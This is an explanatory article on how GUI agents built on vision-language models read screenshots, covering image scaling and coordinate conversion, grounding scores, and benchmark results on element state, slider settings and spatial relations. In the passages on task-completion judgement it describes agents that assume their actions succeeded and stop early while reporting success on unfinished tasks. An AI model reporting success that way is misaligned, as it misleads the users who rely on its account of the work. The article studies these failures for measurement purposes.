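# Where GUI agents misread screens: spatial relations, information spread over several screens, and user intent

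## How a GUI agent reads a screen

A GUI agent is an AI model, with the software around it, that operates the windows, menus, icons and buttons of a computer or phone, known as the graphical user interface (GUI). It works from screenshots and issues clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. A user can tell it to file an expense claim or tidy a folder of photographs, and it uses the same programs a person would.

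A GUI agent usually runs on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, including screen coordinates. In October 2024 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not give the position of a point on a screenshot, but that the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet could. Agents now find large, plainly labelled buttons reliably, but they make mistakes more often when a task depends on the layout of a screen, on facts spread over several screens, or on something the user didn't say.

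### One step of the loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who connect the Claude models to a desktop, describes a typical cycle of looking and acting. The developer's program sends the model the user's instruction and 17 actions it may request, including taking a screenshot, clicking, dragging, typing and waiting. The model replies with a request, such as a left click at (512, 742). The program carries out the click and sends back the result, and the model replies again. This agent loop runs until the model answers without requesting an action or the program reaches its limit on rounds. Researchers call the recorded sequence of screens and actions in one attempt a trajectory.

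The model does not automatically see what each action did. After a click, the program may return only a short text such as "OK", which confirms that it pressed the mouse button but not what was under the pointer. The model can also request several actions at once, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and taking a screenshot. The text then goes wherever the click put the keyboard focus, and the model can't see a bad click until the final screenshot. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes, without checking, that its actions succeeded, and suggests instructing it to take and evaluate a screenshot after each step.

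Even a fresh screenshot omits part of the computer's state. It doesn't show the clipboard's contents, and a program may give little sign of which field will receive the next keystroke or whether it has saved a file. An agent has to infer or remember this hidden state.

### From pixels to tokens and back

Screenshots are usually scaled down before the model processes them. Larger images take more computation, so each model has a maximum image size, and screenshots from many ordinary displays exceed it. For example, a 16-inch MacBook Pro produces screenshots of 3456×2234 pixels, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scales these down before sending them to the model.

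Next, a vision encoder, the part of the network that handles images, cuts the picture into square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that the language model can process alongside text tokens. In Claude models, each patch measures 28×28 pixels. Anthropic's *Vision* gives the number of tokens in an image as ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. OpenAI's models work similarly. According to the company's *Image input token and cost calculator*, they divide a 1024×1024 image into 32×32 patches. The language model takes in the image tokens together with the instruction and the history so far, then writes its next action.

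How much this matters for a small target is a matter of arithmetic. Take an icon 24 pixels wide on a 4K screen, which measures 3840×2160. Older Claude models accept at most 1,568 pixels on the long side, and at that width the icon would be about 10 pixels across. In practice it is slightly smaller, because a second limit, on the number of tokens, takes effect first. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the exact rule, which produces these sizes:

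| | Older Claude models | Claude 4.7 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum image tokens | 1,568 | 4,784 |
| Size of the 4K screenshot after shrinking | 1456×819 | 2576×1449 |
| Width of the 24-pixel icon after shrinking | about 9 pixels | about 16 pixels |
| Width of real screen that one patch covers | about 74 pixels | about 42 pixels |

On an older model, one patch can hold three such icons side by side. If the model aims at the centre of one, it can be off by about four and a half pixels on either side and still hit it. An error of five pixels, a third of one percent of the picture's width, becomes 13 pixels on the real screen, and the click misses. On a newer model, the same error becomes seven or eight pixels on the real screen, and the click still hits.

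Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) reports the same effect in practice. Buttons and input fields are reliable targets at any sensible resolution, but checkboxes, system tray icons and dropdown arrows cause trouble. A 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K screen shrinks to about five pixels when the screenshot is scaled to 1280×720. One remedy is a zoom action, which returns a chosen region at full resolution so the model can inspect it before clicking. Placing the written instruction before the image also improves accuracy. Cutting the screenshot into tiles and drawing a coordinate grid over it brought no consistent gain in Anthropic's internal tests.

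Finally, the program has to scale the model's coordinates up from the shrunken picture to the full screen before it moves the mouse. Suppose the icon's centre lies at (3000, 1500) on the 4K screen. In the picture that an older Claude model receives, it appears at about (1138, 569), and multiplying by 3840/1456 recovers the true position. If the developer assumes that the picture was 1,568 pixels wide, the click lands at about (2786, 1393), more than 200 pixels too far left, and the agent clicks the wrong thing even though the model read the screen correctly.

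Faults like this can also affect research. In *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, a study of how models handle spatial language on screens, Jahin and Parvez (2026) note that three commercial providers shrank large screenshots without notice. On one benchmark, the researchers had to rescale the coordinates in 1,297 of 1,581 records for Claude Sonnet. Models also differ in how they write a position: some use pixels, others fractions between 0 and 1 or whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. A low clicking score therefore means little until the experimenters have ruled out a conversion error. Anthropic's current computer use tools now reject oversized screenshots, which makes the fault less likely. OpenAI advises developers to keep the original resolution when a task needs precise coordinates.

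Screenshots also accumulate in the model's input. Anthropic estimates that each one takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so fifty take 50,000 to 90,000. For some of its models, it suggests keeping only the last three screenshots and discarding older ones in batches. The agent then keeps an early fact, such as an order number from the second screen, only if the model wrote it down in its own text. For the newest Claude models, Anthropic advises against discarding screenshots because doing so invalidates reasoning the model produced after them.

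### Grounding and how researchers score it

Grounding means turning a description of an interface element into its position on the screen. Given a screenshot and the words "the Save button", a model must return a point on that button. A grounding test isolates this skill because the experimenter has already decided what the model should click.

The usual score is point-in-box accuracy, the share of predicted clicks that land inside the rectangle around the correct element. If the rectangle runs from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂), a click at (x, y) counts as correct when x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂. The rectangle for the icon above runs from (2988, 1488) to (3012, 1512), so a click at (3011, 1511) is correct. A click at (3013, 1500), one pixel past the edge, scores zero, the same as a click in the opposite corner of the screen.

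That strictness suits real use, where a near miss on a button does nothing or presses its neighbour. It is less helpful for diagnosis, because it doesn't distinguish poor aim from misunderstanding. Jahin and Parvez therefore add a loose score, which accepts any click whose distance from the rectangle's centre is no more than twice the rectangle's diagonal. For a 24-pixel icon, that is a radius of about 68 pixels. Comparing the two scores helps distinguish these errors when the icon stands alone. On a crowded toolbar, a circle that wide includes several neighbouring icons, so a click on the wrong one can pass the loose test.

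### Accessibility trees

Besides pixels, an agent can use the accessibility tree, a structured description of the interface that operating systems and browsers maintain for screen readers and other aids for disabled users. The tree lists each element's role, name and state, and often its exact position and size. Elements are nested as they are in the interface, so a window might contain a dialog, which contains a ticked checkbox named "Remember me". An agent that receives the tree can look up the checkbox's position instead of estimating it from an image.

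The tree's quality depends on the program that supplies it. Developers leave some buttons unnamed, and applications that paint their own interface, such as games and remote desktop windows, may expose almost nothing. A busy page can also yield thousands of entries, and the tree carries little of the information that a person gets from colour or visual grouping. What an agent can observe also varies by platform, which is one reason Wu and Yang (2026), in *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk of graphical user interface agents*, argue for treating web, mobile and desktop agents as distinct. In a browser, a program can read the page's underlying structure, the document object model, directly. This sometimes helps an agent that works from images, because a screenshot can miss part of the interface. Anthropic points out that the operating system draws certain dropdown menus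 outside the area that a browser screenshot captures, so the model cannot see them.

An agent can use an accessibility tree instead of interpreting the screen visually, so a fair comparison has to record which agents had one. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) records this for OSWorld-Verified, a widely used benchmark in which agents carry out short tasks on a real desktop and a program checks the result. In August 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the tasks with no accessibility tree and no option of acting through code, so screenshots are enough, at least for short tasks.

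### General and GUI-specialised models

General VLMs, such as the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen-VL models, are trained for many purposes. GUI-specialised models, such as OS-Atlas, UI-TARS, UI-Venus and GUI-Owl, are VLMs with further training on screenshots, element locations or recorded computer use. They often begin as general models. OS-Atlas-Base-7B, for instance, comes from the same Qwen family as two of the general models in Jahin and Parvez's study.

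The boundary is blurry because the makers of general models also train them to use computers. In 2024, Anthropic described training Claude to interpret a screen and then count pixels to place the cursor. Some agents combine two models, with a strong reasoner choosing the next step and a smaller or more precise model finding the place to click. This split makes sense because a model that reasons better does not always click more precisely. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6, which was the better reasoner.

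### Why finding the button is not enough

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, but in June 2026 it completed only 20.6% of the workflows in *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a harder successor with 108 long tasks such as submitting a reimbursement claim. A typical task in the successor takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. According to Epoch AI, a workflow counts as complete only if it passes every checkpoint, and there are about 27 per task. Scores have since risen. The benchmark tracker Steel.dev lists 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 on a version with modified tasks and grading.

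Length alone could explain much of the gap. Agents take about 30 steps on an original OSWorld task and more than 300 on one of the long workflows. If each step carries the same independent risk of ruining the task, a success rate of 83.5% over 30 steps implies a risk of about 0.6% per step, and only about 15% of attempts would succeed over 318 steps. This is only a rough check, because real agents can undo some mistakes and some steps are riskier than others. Still, the drop from 83.5% to 20.6% is not enough to tell which ability is failing. XLANG Lab and collaborators conclude from their own analysis that basic control of the interface is not the main problem.

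"Understanding a screen" can mean several things. Suppose a user writes, "Reply to the landlord's last email with the total from the invoice I downloaded." The agent must first recognise elements, such as a curved arrow that means Reply or a grey button that will not respond. It must also relate them in space, since the landlord's latest message may be the third row in the list and the right Send button is the one inside the reply window.

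The invoice task requires information from more than one screenshot. The total was visible in another program several steps earlier, and the agent has to connect that screen with the email now in front of it and notice whether the reply was sent. The agent also has to understand what the user wants. If the downloads folder holds two invoices, it may have to work out which one the user meant, or stop and ask, even when everything on the screen is legible.

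## Recognising elements and reading their state

To use a button, switch or menu, an agent has to recognise the element, locate it and read its state, such as whether a switch is on, a box is ticked, a tab is selected or a button is greyed out. This state is usually visible in the screenshot, unlike the clipboard or an unsaved file, but sometimes only as a paler shade of grey.

Most published scores for basic perception measure how well a model finds elements, and models have become very good at this. Fewer experiments test whether a model knows what an element does and what state it is in, and their results are weaker.

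### Finding the element

Researchers usually measure grounding on ScreenSpot-V2 and ScreenSpot-Pro, two collections of still screenshots with short instructions and marked targets. ScreenSpot-V2 has 1,272 items from phones, websites and desktop programs. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 items, all from high-resolution desktop screens, covering 23 professional applications on three operating systems. Professional software fills a large screen with small, similar icons, so shrinking the screenshot hurts a model more.

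Qwen-UI-Agent, which Alibaba released in July 2026, scores 97.5% on ScreenSpot-V2 and 76.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Alibaba's MAI-UI Team (2026), in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, compared it with about two dozen other models, some of them both with and without zoom. These are some of the results, as point-in-box accuracy in percent:

| Model | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-Pro with zoom |
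|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent-27B | 97.5 | 76.6 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 96.6 | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 96.6 | 65.3 | 80.7 |
| Qwen-UI-Agent-4B | 94.9 | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| MAI-UI-2B | 92.5 | 57.4 | 62.8 |

ScreenSpot-V2 no longer separates good models. The top score, 97.5%, leaves about 32 misses, and the runner-up in the full comparison, at 96.7%, has only about ten more. Even the two-billion-parameter model in the last row gets more than 90% of items right.

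ScreenSpot-Pro still separates the models, but much of what it measures is visual acuity. Without zoom, Qwen-UI-Agent leads Seed 2.1 Pro by 11 points. With zoom, the lead shrinks to less than one point, which suggests that Seed 2.1 Pro's errors often came from failing to make out the target rather than from misunderstanding what to find. Zooming also removes competing icons from view, so sharper detail may not account for the whole gain. Even with zoom, every model in the table misses at least 18% of the targets.

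That comparison included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, some of which score higher. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools, or about 115 misses. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%. The announcement also lists 87.3% for Claude Fable 5, but OpenAI took that score from Claude Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so faster settings may be less accurate.

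Qwen-UI-Agent scores lower on other grounding tests, with 78.5% on OSWorld-G-Refined and 70.0% on UI-Vision, both of which use desktop software. In some of the tests, the instruction describes the target by its function or surroundings, so the model can't just look for a matching label.

### What a correct click leaves open

Suppose a user says "turn on Wi-Fi" and the switch on the settings page is already on. A grounding test would count a click on the switch as correct because it lands inside the rectangle, but on a real phone that click would turn Wi-Fi off.

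A model can also click inside the correct rectangle by matching the word "Save" in the instruction to the word "Save" on the screen, or by aiming for the top right corner when asked for a close button, because Windows programs usually put it there. These shortcuts work on most screens, but neither takes into account what the button does or whether a dialog in front of it has made it unresponsive.

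A hit shows that the model found the right place for one instruction on one screen. To learn more, researchers have to ask the model about the element directly, require the click to produce a particular result, or change the instruction and check whether the model still clicks in the same place.

### Knowing what an element does and what state it is in

*GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests models without requiring them to click. The researchers marked the relevant element on the screenshot with a red box or dot and asked a multiple-choice or yes/no question about it, so a model that clicks inaccurately could still answer. The benchmark has 3,483 questions on 292 applications across six platforms. To make sure the questions required looking at the screenshot, the researchers removed those that a small model could answer from the text alone.

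They tested twelve models, most of them from 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five:

| Question | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-Chat | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does this element do? | 84 | 84 | 84 | 82 | 68 |
| What state is the interface in? | 83 | 81 | 79 | 75 | 53 |
| Which screen follows this action? | 75 | 71 | 72 | 50 | 52 |
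| Is the task finished? | 69 | 68 | 69 | 70 | 16 |
| What is the right order of steps? | 95 | 93 | 91 | 92 | 49 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that models generally know what elements do but have trouble tracking their state. Eleven of the twelve models scored lower on state than on function, but for o3, the best model overall, the difference is one point, which is too small to support the claim. The difference is seven points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so trouble with state looks more like a problem for weaker models than a general one.

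In one of the state questions that the leading models got wrong, a panel announcing new features in the Safari browser lies over a grid of icons, and the model must say whether the panel blocks them. o3, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered that it does. Gemini reasoned that the panel was a modal window, which disables everything behind it until the user closes it. The panel was only a notice, and the icons still worked. The models had recognised a familiar kind of object and assumed it was in its usual state.

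The evidence that models have trouble judging task completion is stronger, because no model scored above 70.3%. The model receives a task and the last few screenshots of an attempt, and answers yes, no or unknown to whether the task is complete. Some of the failed attempts are successful ones with the final screenshot deleted, so a model that answers yes whenever the steps look sensible will get those wrong. In another case, the task was to remove the Freeform application from the Dock, the row of icons at the edge of a Mac's screen. Someone had removed a different application, but the same three models answered that the task was complete. An agent that makes this mistake in real use stops early and reports success.

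The same models put the steps of a task in order more than 90% of the time, so they mostly had the procedure right, but they were bad at judging whether the screens they were shown matched it.

Training a model on computer use doesn't automatically teach it what interface elements do. Further training turned Qwen2.5-VL-7B into UI-TARS-1.5-7B and raised its score on task completion from 16% to 39%, but its score on what elements do fell from 68% to 59%. Shi and colleagues suspect that the training made the model worse at following the format of the questions. If so, it may still have some of the knowledge it appears to have lost.

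They also tried to show that this knowledge matters in practice. When UI-TARS-1.5-7B had to add a note to a slide, it kept inserting comments and text boxes. It completed the task once the researchers told it that the View menu opens the notes pane. Across the original OSWorld tasks, adding a plan written by o3 to each instruction raised the model's success rate from 24.8% to 30.8%.

A second experiment is less convincing. The researchers turned 39 of their questions into small tasks, such as restricting search results to Japan with a single switch. Models that had answered a question wrongly never completed the matching task, and Shi and colleagues take this to mean that the knowledge is necessary. But the models rarely completed a task even after a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 20%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao model completed none. When a model fails every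 task, its failures after wrong answers can't show that the knowledge is necessary. The experiment better supports the finding that a model can describe a control correctly and still be unable to operate it.

### From the right control to the right setting

The difference between finding a control and operating it is easy to measure with a slider. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a volume slider that is at 45.2% and should be moved to 77.7%. A click anywhere on the slider would pass an ordinary grounding test, but on a 1920×1080 screen the region that sets the right volume is only about 42 pixels wide and 36 high.

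FineState-Bench has 2,209 such items, divided fairly evenly between desktop, web and mobile screens. They cover 23 kinds of control, including switches, checkboxes, date pickers and the dividers between panes. Each item states an exact goal and has two kinds of rectangle, one around the whole control and one around the part that achieves the goal. The model gives one point to locate the control and another to show where it would operate the control.

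The second point was wrong far more often than the first. UGround-7B, a GUI-specialised model, found the control in 53.0% of items and the right setting in 22.8%, the best result of the eight models tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash managed 36.4% and 10.0%, and GPT-4o 24.8% and 4.3%. Continuous controls caused the most trouble. In a breakdown by control type, UGround found 82.1% of the sliders and set none of them correctly. With steppers, which have separate plus and minus buttons, it found 96.7% and operated 80.0% correctly. (The same breakdown gives every model 0% even for finding dropdowns and date pickers. That looks like a fault in the data, and those rows are best ignored.)

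Ji and colleagues then looked for the cause by giving the models hints. One hint was a written description of the target, and the other was a rectangle showing where to act. The hints came from another prompt to a model, so they could be wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the percentage of correct settings changed as follows:

| Hint, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash itself | Mobile | Web | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
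| None | 17.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 |
| Description only | 17.9 | 11.9 | 0.8 |
| Rectangle only | 26.1 | 24.7 | 13.1 |
| Both | 29.8 | 27.2 | 15.4 |

The description alone made almost no difference, so the model was probably interpreting the instruction correctly without it. The rectangle helped a great deal, even though Gemini itself had drawn it. The model could often find the right region when the researchers asked for a region first and a click second, but missed it when they asked for the click straight away. Part of the failure therefore comes from how the researchers posed the question. The answer format may also have contributed. The researchers asked every model for fractions between 0 and 1, whichever format it normally uses, and a coordinate error could produce a score like Gemini's near-zero result on desktop screens.

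There are other reasons to expect better performance in real use. An agent that sets a slider to 74% can take another screenshot and try again, or press an arrow key, while FineState-Bench allows one attempt on a still image. The image doesn't change, so a setting counts as correct if the chosen point falls inside an annotated region. People don't fully agree on those regions. When two annotators marked the same 200 items, their rectangles for the sensitive part typically overlapped by 68%, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two covered. The models are also old, and GPT-6 Astra might do much better. The method still applies to newer models. The ScreenSpot benchmarks don't label the state that a click should produce, so even a perfect score on them would leave this ability untested.

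### One element, many descriptions

People describe the same button in different ways. In a word processor, one user might ask for the Pictures button, another for the icon between Table and Online Pictures, and a third for the first picture icon in the Illustrations group. A person who understands the toolbar would click the same place for all three requests. Most grounding tests include only one description per element, usually the obvious one.

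Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, built the GUI Grounding Sensitivity Benchmark, which describes each interface element in many different ways. They picked one element on each of 100 Windows screens, preferring elements that were easy to see but easy to confuse with their neighbours. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions, using each element's appearance, its position or both. Automatic checks removed descriptions that were false or fitted more than one element, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand. That left 1,712 descriptions, about 17 for each element.

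The researchers measured how far a model's clicks for one element scattered around their common centre, relative to the diagonal of the element's rectangle. For OpenAI's Operator, an agent from early 2025, the average distance was 0.32 diagonals and the average worst case was 1.33. On an element with a diagonal of 100 pixels, a typical click would be 32 pixels from the centre of the group and the worst one 133 pixels, which is outside the element or near its edge. The researchers also counted the clicks that missed the rectangle, because a model that always clicked the same wrong button would get a perfect score for scatter.

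The table lists those misses alongside accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro for seven of the twelve models, all in percent. The last column shows the results after the researchers introduced spelling mistakes, synonyms and paraphrases into the clearest descriptions.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy | Misses, varied descriptions | Misses, clear descriptions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 36.6 | 13.52 | 2.96 |
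| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 61.6 | 20.61 | 2.50 |
| UGround-V1-7B | 31.1 | 22.55 | 1.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 47.6 | 28.44 | 2.73 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9 | 29.96 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.6 | 41.20 | 4.82 |
| Jedi-7B | 39.5 | 77.39 | 7.58 |

UGround missed about one click in 80 when a clear description was only reworded, but more than one in five when the element was described in a different way. So the models had trouble with descriptions that relied on something other than the element's most obvious feature, rather than with unfamiliar words.

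UI-TARS beats Operator by 25 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but misses more often here. ScreenSpot-Pro favours models that can pick out tiny icons on huge screens, while the elements here are relatively large and clear, so a model could be good at one test and poor at the other without either score being misleading. Jandial and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they take such reversals as evidence that good benchmark scores don't reflect real understanding.

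Zooming in gave no clear benefit this time. Cropping the screenshot to the area around the element raised the share of clicks that UI-TARS missed from 20.61% to 33.24%, and hardly changed Operator's results. Some crops may have cut off landmarks that the descriptions mentioned. Still, the contrast with ScreenSpot-Pro, where zooming helped every model in the comparison above, suggests that these misses have less to do with how small the elements appear.

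Jandial and colleagues also automated the search for descriptions that make a particular model fail. Their program analyses the descriptions a model handled correctly, identifies what made them easy and writes harder ones, for up to ten rounds. The paper reports a success rate of up to 84%, but this is the share of the descriptions causing failures that people judged accurate, not the share of elements for which the program found such a description. Descriptions that made UGround-V1-7B fail also made UI-TARS fail about a third of the time and Operator one time in eight, so the models share only some of their weaknesses.

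Models missed the fewest elements when the description combined an element's appearance with its position, and the most when it gave only the position. Jahin and Parvez designed GUI-PRIMITIVES to study position-only descriptions, where the model has to work out the answer from the screen's layout.

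## Spatial relations between elements on one screen

People often identify things on a screen by position. A shopping basket has a Remove button beside every product, and users can tell which product each one removes only from the button's position.

To follow the instruction "click the button to the right of Save", a model has to find Save (the anchor), find the buttons around it (the candidates), and work out which of them is on the right. If it can't find Save, it clicks somewhere unrelated. If it ignores "to the right of", it may click Save itself, and if it confuses left with right, it clicks the wrong neighbour. Point-in-box accuracy counts all of these clicks as the same kind of miss.

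### Pairs of questions about the same screenshot

Jahin and Parvez built GUI-PRIMITIVES to tell such errors apart. Its 994 items form 497 pairs. The two items in a pair share a screenshot and an anchor but ask for contrasting relations, so each has a different correct answer. In one pair, the anchor is "break debugger" and the targets are the icons to its left and right. A model that always clicks the most eye-catching element can get only one of the two right.

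The pairs cover seven relations, with 142 items for each. Of these items, 290 use real desktop screenshots from *UI-Vision* (Nayak, Jian and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 83 desktop applications. A program drew the screens for the other 704. All the items on containment (one element inside another) and occlusion (one element partly covering another) are artificial, because collections of real screenshots rarely record which elements sit inside or behind others.

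Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 19 models, at 31.3%. GPT-5 scored 26.5%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 22.0% and the GUI-specialised OS-Atlas-Base-7B 10.1%. The better models did well only on list position, where five of them got between 80% and 83% of the items right.

Five people also checked a sample of the items. On the 185 that they accepted as clear, their majority answer was correct 96.9% of the time, while Opus scored 32.4%. But the tasks were different. The annotators chose between two marked boxes, so random guessing would have scored 50%, while the models could click anywhere on the screen.

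Some of the models' correct answers may also come from guessing familiar positions. When Jahin and Parvez replaced each screenshot with one from a different item on the same relation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell only from 22.0% to 14.8%. This is probably because the artificial screens share a layout, with a toolbar at the top, a list on the left and tiles in the middle. With a blank image, the model scored 6.5%.

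### Where the clicks landed

A model can have low accuracy and still be good at choosing between the candidates. For example, a model might be asked 100 times to click the element to the left or right of an anchor. If 80 clicks land on neither candidate, 18 on the correct one and two on the other, its accuracy is 18%, but 90% of the clicks that land on a candidate (18 of 20) are correct.

The real results are similar. Jahin and Parvez sorted all 18,886 answers from the 19 models by where the click landed. The table's first three columns of figures are percentages of all answers, a few of which contained no readable position. The last column counts only clicks that landed on a candidate.

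| Relation | Correct candidate | Other candidate | Neither | Correct when on a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right of the anchor | 14.8 | 1.6 | 83.2 | 90 |
| Above or below the anchor | 16.1 | 1.7 | 79.2 | 90 |
| Nearest to or farthest from the anchor | 6.1 | 0.7 | 92.4 | 89 |
| Position in a list | 31.1 | 6.8 | 60.3 | 82 |
| Same row or same column | 4.7 | 1.7 | 92.5 | 73 |
| Fully visible or partly hidden | 6.1 | 4.9 | 88.1 | 55 |
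| Containment | 3.2 | 2.6 | 91.9 | 55 |

Jahin and Parvez conclude that most failures come from trouble locating the candidates rather than misunderstanding the relation. The table shows that, on the artificial and real screens together, models didn't often click the element on the opposite side of the anchor, but it is weaker evidence that the models understood the relation on the other 60 to 92% of items.

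A click that lands on a candidate probably comes from an easier item, where the model got everything else right. When the researchers also counted near misses (clicks within one box diagonal of a candidate's centre), the share of correct choices fell from 82–90% to 69–77% for the four relations at the top of the table. It fell to 53% for rows and columns, so that result depends on the counting rule.

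The "neither" column also includes clicks on the anchor. A model that is told to click "to the right of Save" and clicks Save has found the anchor but ignored the relation, yet this count groups it with models that never found the right part of the screen. Jahin and Parvez found that 28% of Opus's failures and 21% of GPT-5's landed on or close to the anchor. Some of those clicks may have been aimed at the neighbour and fallen short, but they still make it hard to attribute all the failures to the search for candidates.

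For containment and occlusion, the models that clicked one of the candidates picked the correct one no more often than chance. In one occlusion pair, a dialog partly covers one Reset button and leaves another fully visible. The four models the researchers examined closely clicked the partly covered button both times, whichever one the instruction asked for.

These two results rest on a narrow set of screens. The 142 containment items use only four different anchors, and the occlusion items use 13. The paper describes the containment pairs in two ways. In one, the model chooses between an element inside a panel and one outside it. In the other, it chooses between an element and the panel around it, so a click on the element would land inside both rectangles. The researchers recorded no such click, so it isn't clear which choice the models faced.

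### Getting both halves of a pair right

Pair consistency is the share of pairs in which a model answers both items correctly. If a model is right with probability x on each item and its answers are independent, it should get both right with probability x², so a model with 30% accuracy would have a pair consistency of 9%. If some screenshots are harder than others, the two answers will tend to be right or wrong together, and consistency will be above x².

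In GUI-PRIMITIVES, pair consistency is usually below x², so a model that gets the "left of" item right is more likely to get the "right of" item wrong than if the two answers were independent. Jahin and Parvez give two explanations that don't fit together well. When they present the result, they attribute it to the relation word, because the picture stays the same. In their introduction, they say that clicks outside both candidates and other differences in wording also play a part. About half the pairs vary the verb or the name for the element as well as the relation. They add that pair consistency can't be interpreted without counts of where the clicks landed.

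The best evidence that the relation word caused the failures is that models often clicked in nearly the same place for both items in a pair. This happened in 37% of the failed pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 25% for Opus and 24% for GPT-5. But two clicks counted as nearly the same if they were closer together than a tenth of the screenshot's shorter side, which is 108 pixels on a 1920×1080 screen. In at least a quarter of the pairs, the two correct answers are closer than that, so clicks aimed at different elements could be counted as nearly the same.

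A simple bias can also push consistency below x². Suppose a model is right on 40% of "left of" items and 20% of "right of" items, and the answers are independent. Its average accuracy is 30%, so x² is 9%, but it gets both right only 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of the time. In general, with accuracies a and b,

ab = x² − ((a − b) / 2)², where x = (a + b) / 2.

The models have such a bias. Fifteen of the 19 scored higher on "left of" than on "right of", and the average gap was 17 points. By the formula, a 17-point gap accounts for a shortfall of about 0.7 points. A larger shortfall would need another cause, such as repeated clicks in the same place.

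### Marking the candidates

Set-of-mark prompting means drawing numbered labels on screen elements so that the model can name a number instead of giving coordinates. Jahin and Parvez labeled only the two candidates, in random order, so that the model didn't have to search the screen, and asked it which number to click. The table gives accuracy in percent for the four models they tested this way.

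| Model | Without labels | With both candidates labelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22 | 57 |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 10 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31 | 40 |

For OS-Atlas and Qwen2.5-VL, most of these large gains came from the labels making the answer easier to guess. A model that guesses between two labels is right 50% of the time. OS-Atlas did no better than that, and Qwen2.5-VL did only a little better. Qwen2.5-VL had scored 81% on list position by clicking, but the labels reduced its accuracy there by 32 points, to about the level of guessing.

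GPT-5's result is much stronger evidence. It could clearly tell the candidates apart once it had identified them. If it had guessed on containment and occlusion, it would have scored only about 86%, even with every answer right on the other five relations. So it probably used the relation on at least one of those two, even though the 19 models together chose at random.

Without labels, Opus landed on a candidate in 62 of the 185 checked items and chose the correct one in 60 of them. Oddly, its accuracy with labels was below 50%. Jahin and Parvez suggest that Opus already reasons about the unlabelled image the way labels encourage, but if so, it should have scored far above 50% with labels. Trouble reading the labels, or answers in an unexpected form, would better explain the low score.

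Labelling the candidates can diagnose the failure but not repair it. The researchers could draw the labels only because they already knew the answer was one of two elements. In real use, another program has to detect and label everything on the screen, and screenshots in UI-Vision contain 71 labelled elements on average. That program can also miss the element the user wants. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a toolbar on which the requested control received no label, so the model had no correct number to choose.

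Jahin and Parvez tested two other remedies, only on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One was a step-by-step prompt that named the relation and asked the model to reason before clicking. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which is within the range of chance. The model named the relation correctly in its reasoning but then gave the wrong coordinates.

The other was activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs. The researchers took the average difference between the network's internal values on items the model had got right and on items it had got wrong, then added that difference to eight of the network's layers as it worked on new items. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, again too little to rule out chance. The same method did change the length of the model's answers when they used it for that purpose, so the steering itself worked. They take both failures as a sign that the problem lies in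 perception rather than reasoning, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one seven-billion-parameter model.

### Why the scores on real screenshots were so low

Accuracy was close to zero on the real screenshots in GUI-PRIMITIVES. Of the seven models Jahin and Parvez list separately, Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 2.8% of the targets and the other six hit none. These results are hard to reconcile with those on ScreenSpot-Pro, where Fu and colleagues measured 57.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 74.8% for GPT-5.5 without zooming.

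About 12% of the clicks from the strongest models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, on real screenshots landed on a candidate, and 91% of those were on the correct one. Their accuracy was therefore about 11%, which is very low but contradicts the paper's statement that accuracy was essentially zero for every model.

Image shrinking seems unlikely to explain why models score lower on UI-Vision than on ScreenSpot-Pro. The researchers reduced images for the commercial models to at most 1,500 pixels on the long side. According to *FocusUI* (2026), screenshots average 1851×1034 pixels in UI-Vision and 3267×1727 in ScreenSpot-Pro. The limit therefore reduces the average width by about a fifth in UI-Vision and by more than half in ScreenSpot-Pro, so it should lower scores more on ScreenSpot-Pro.

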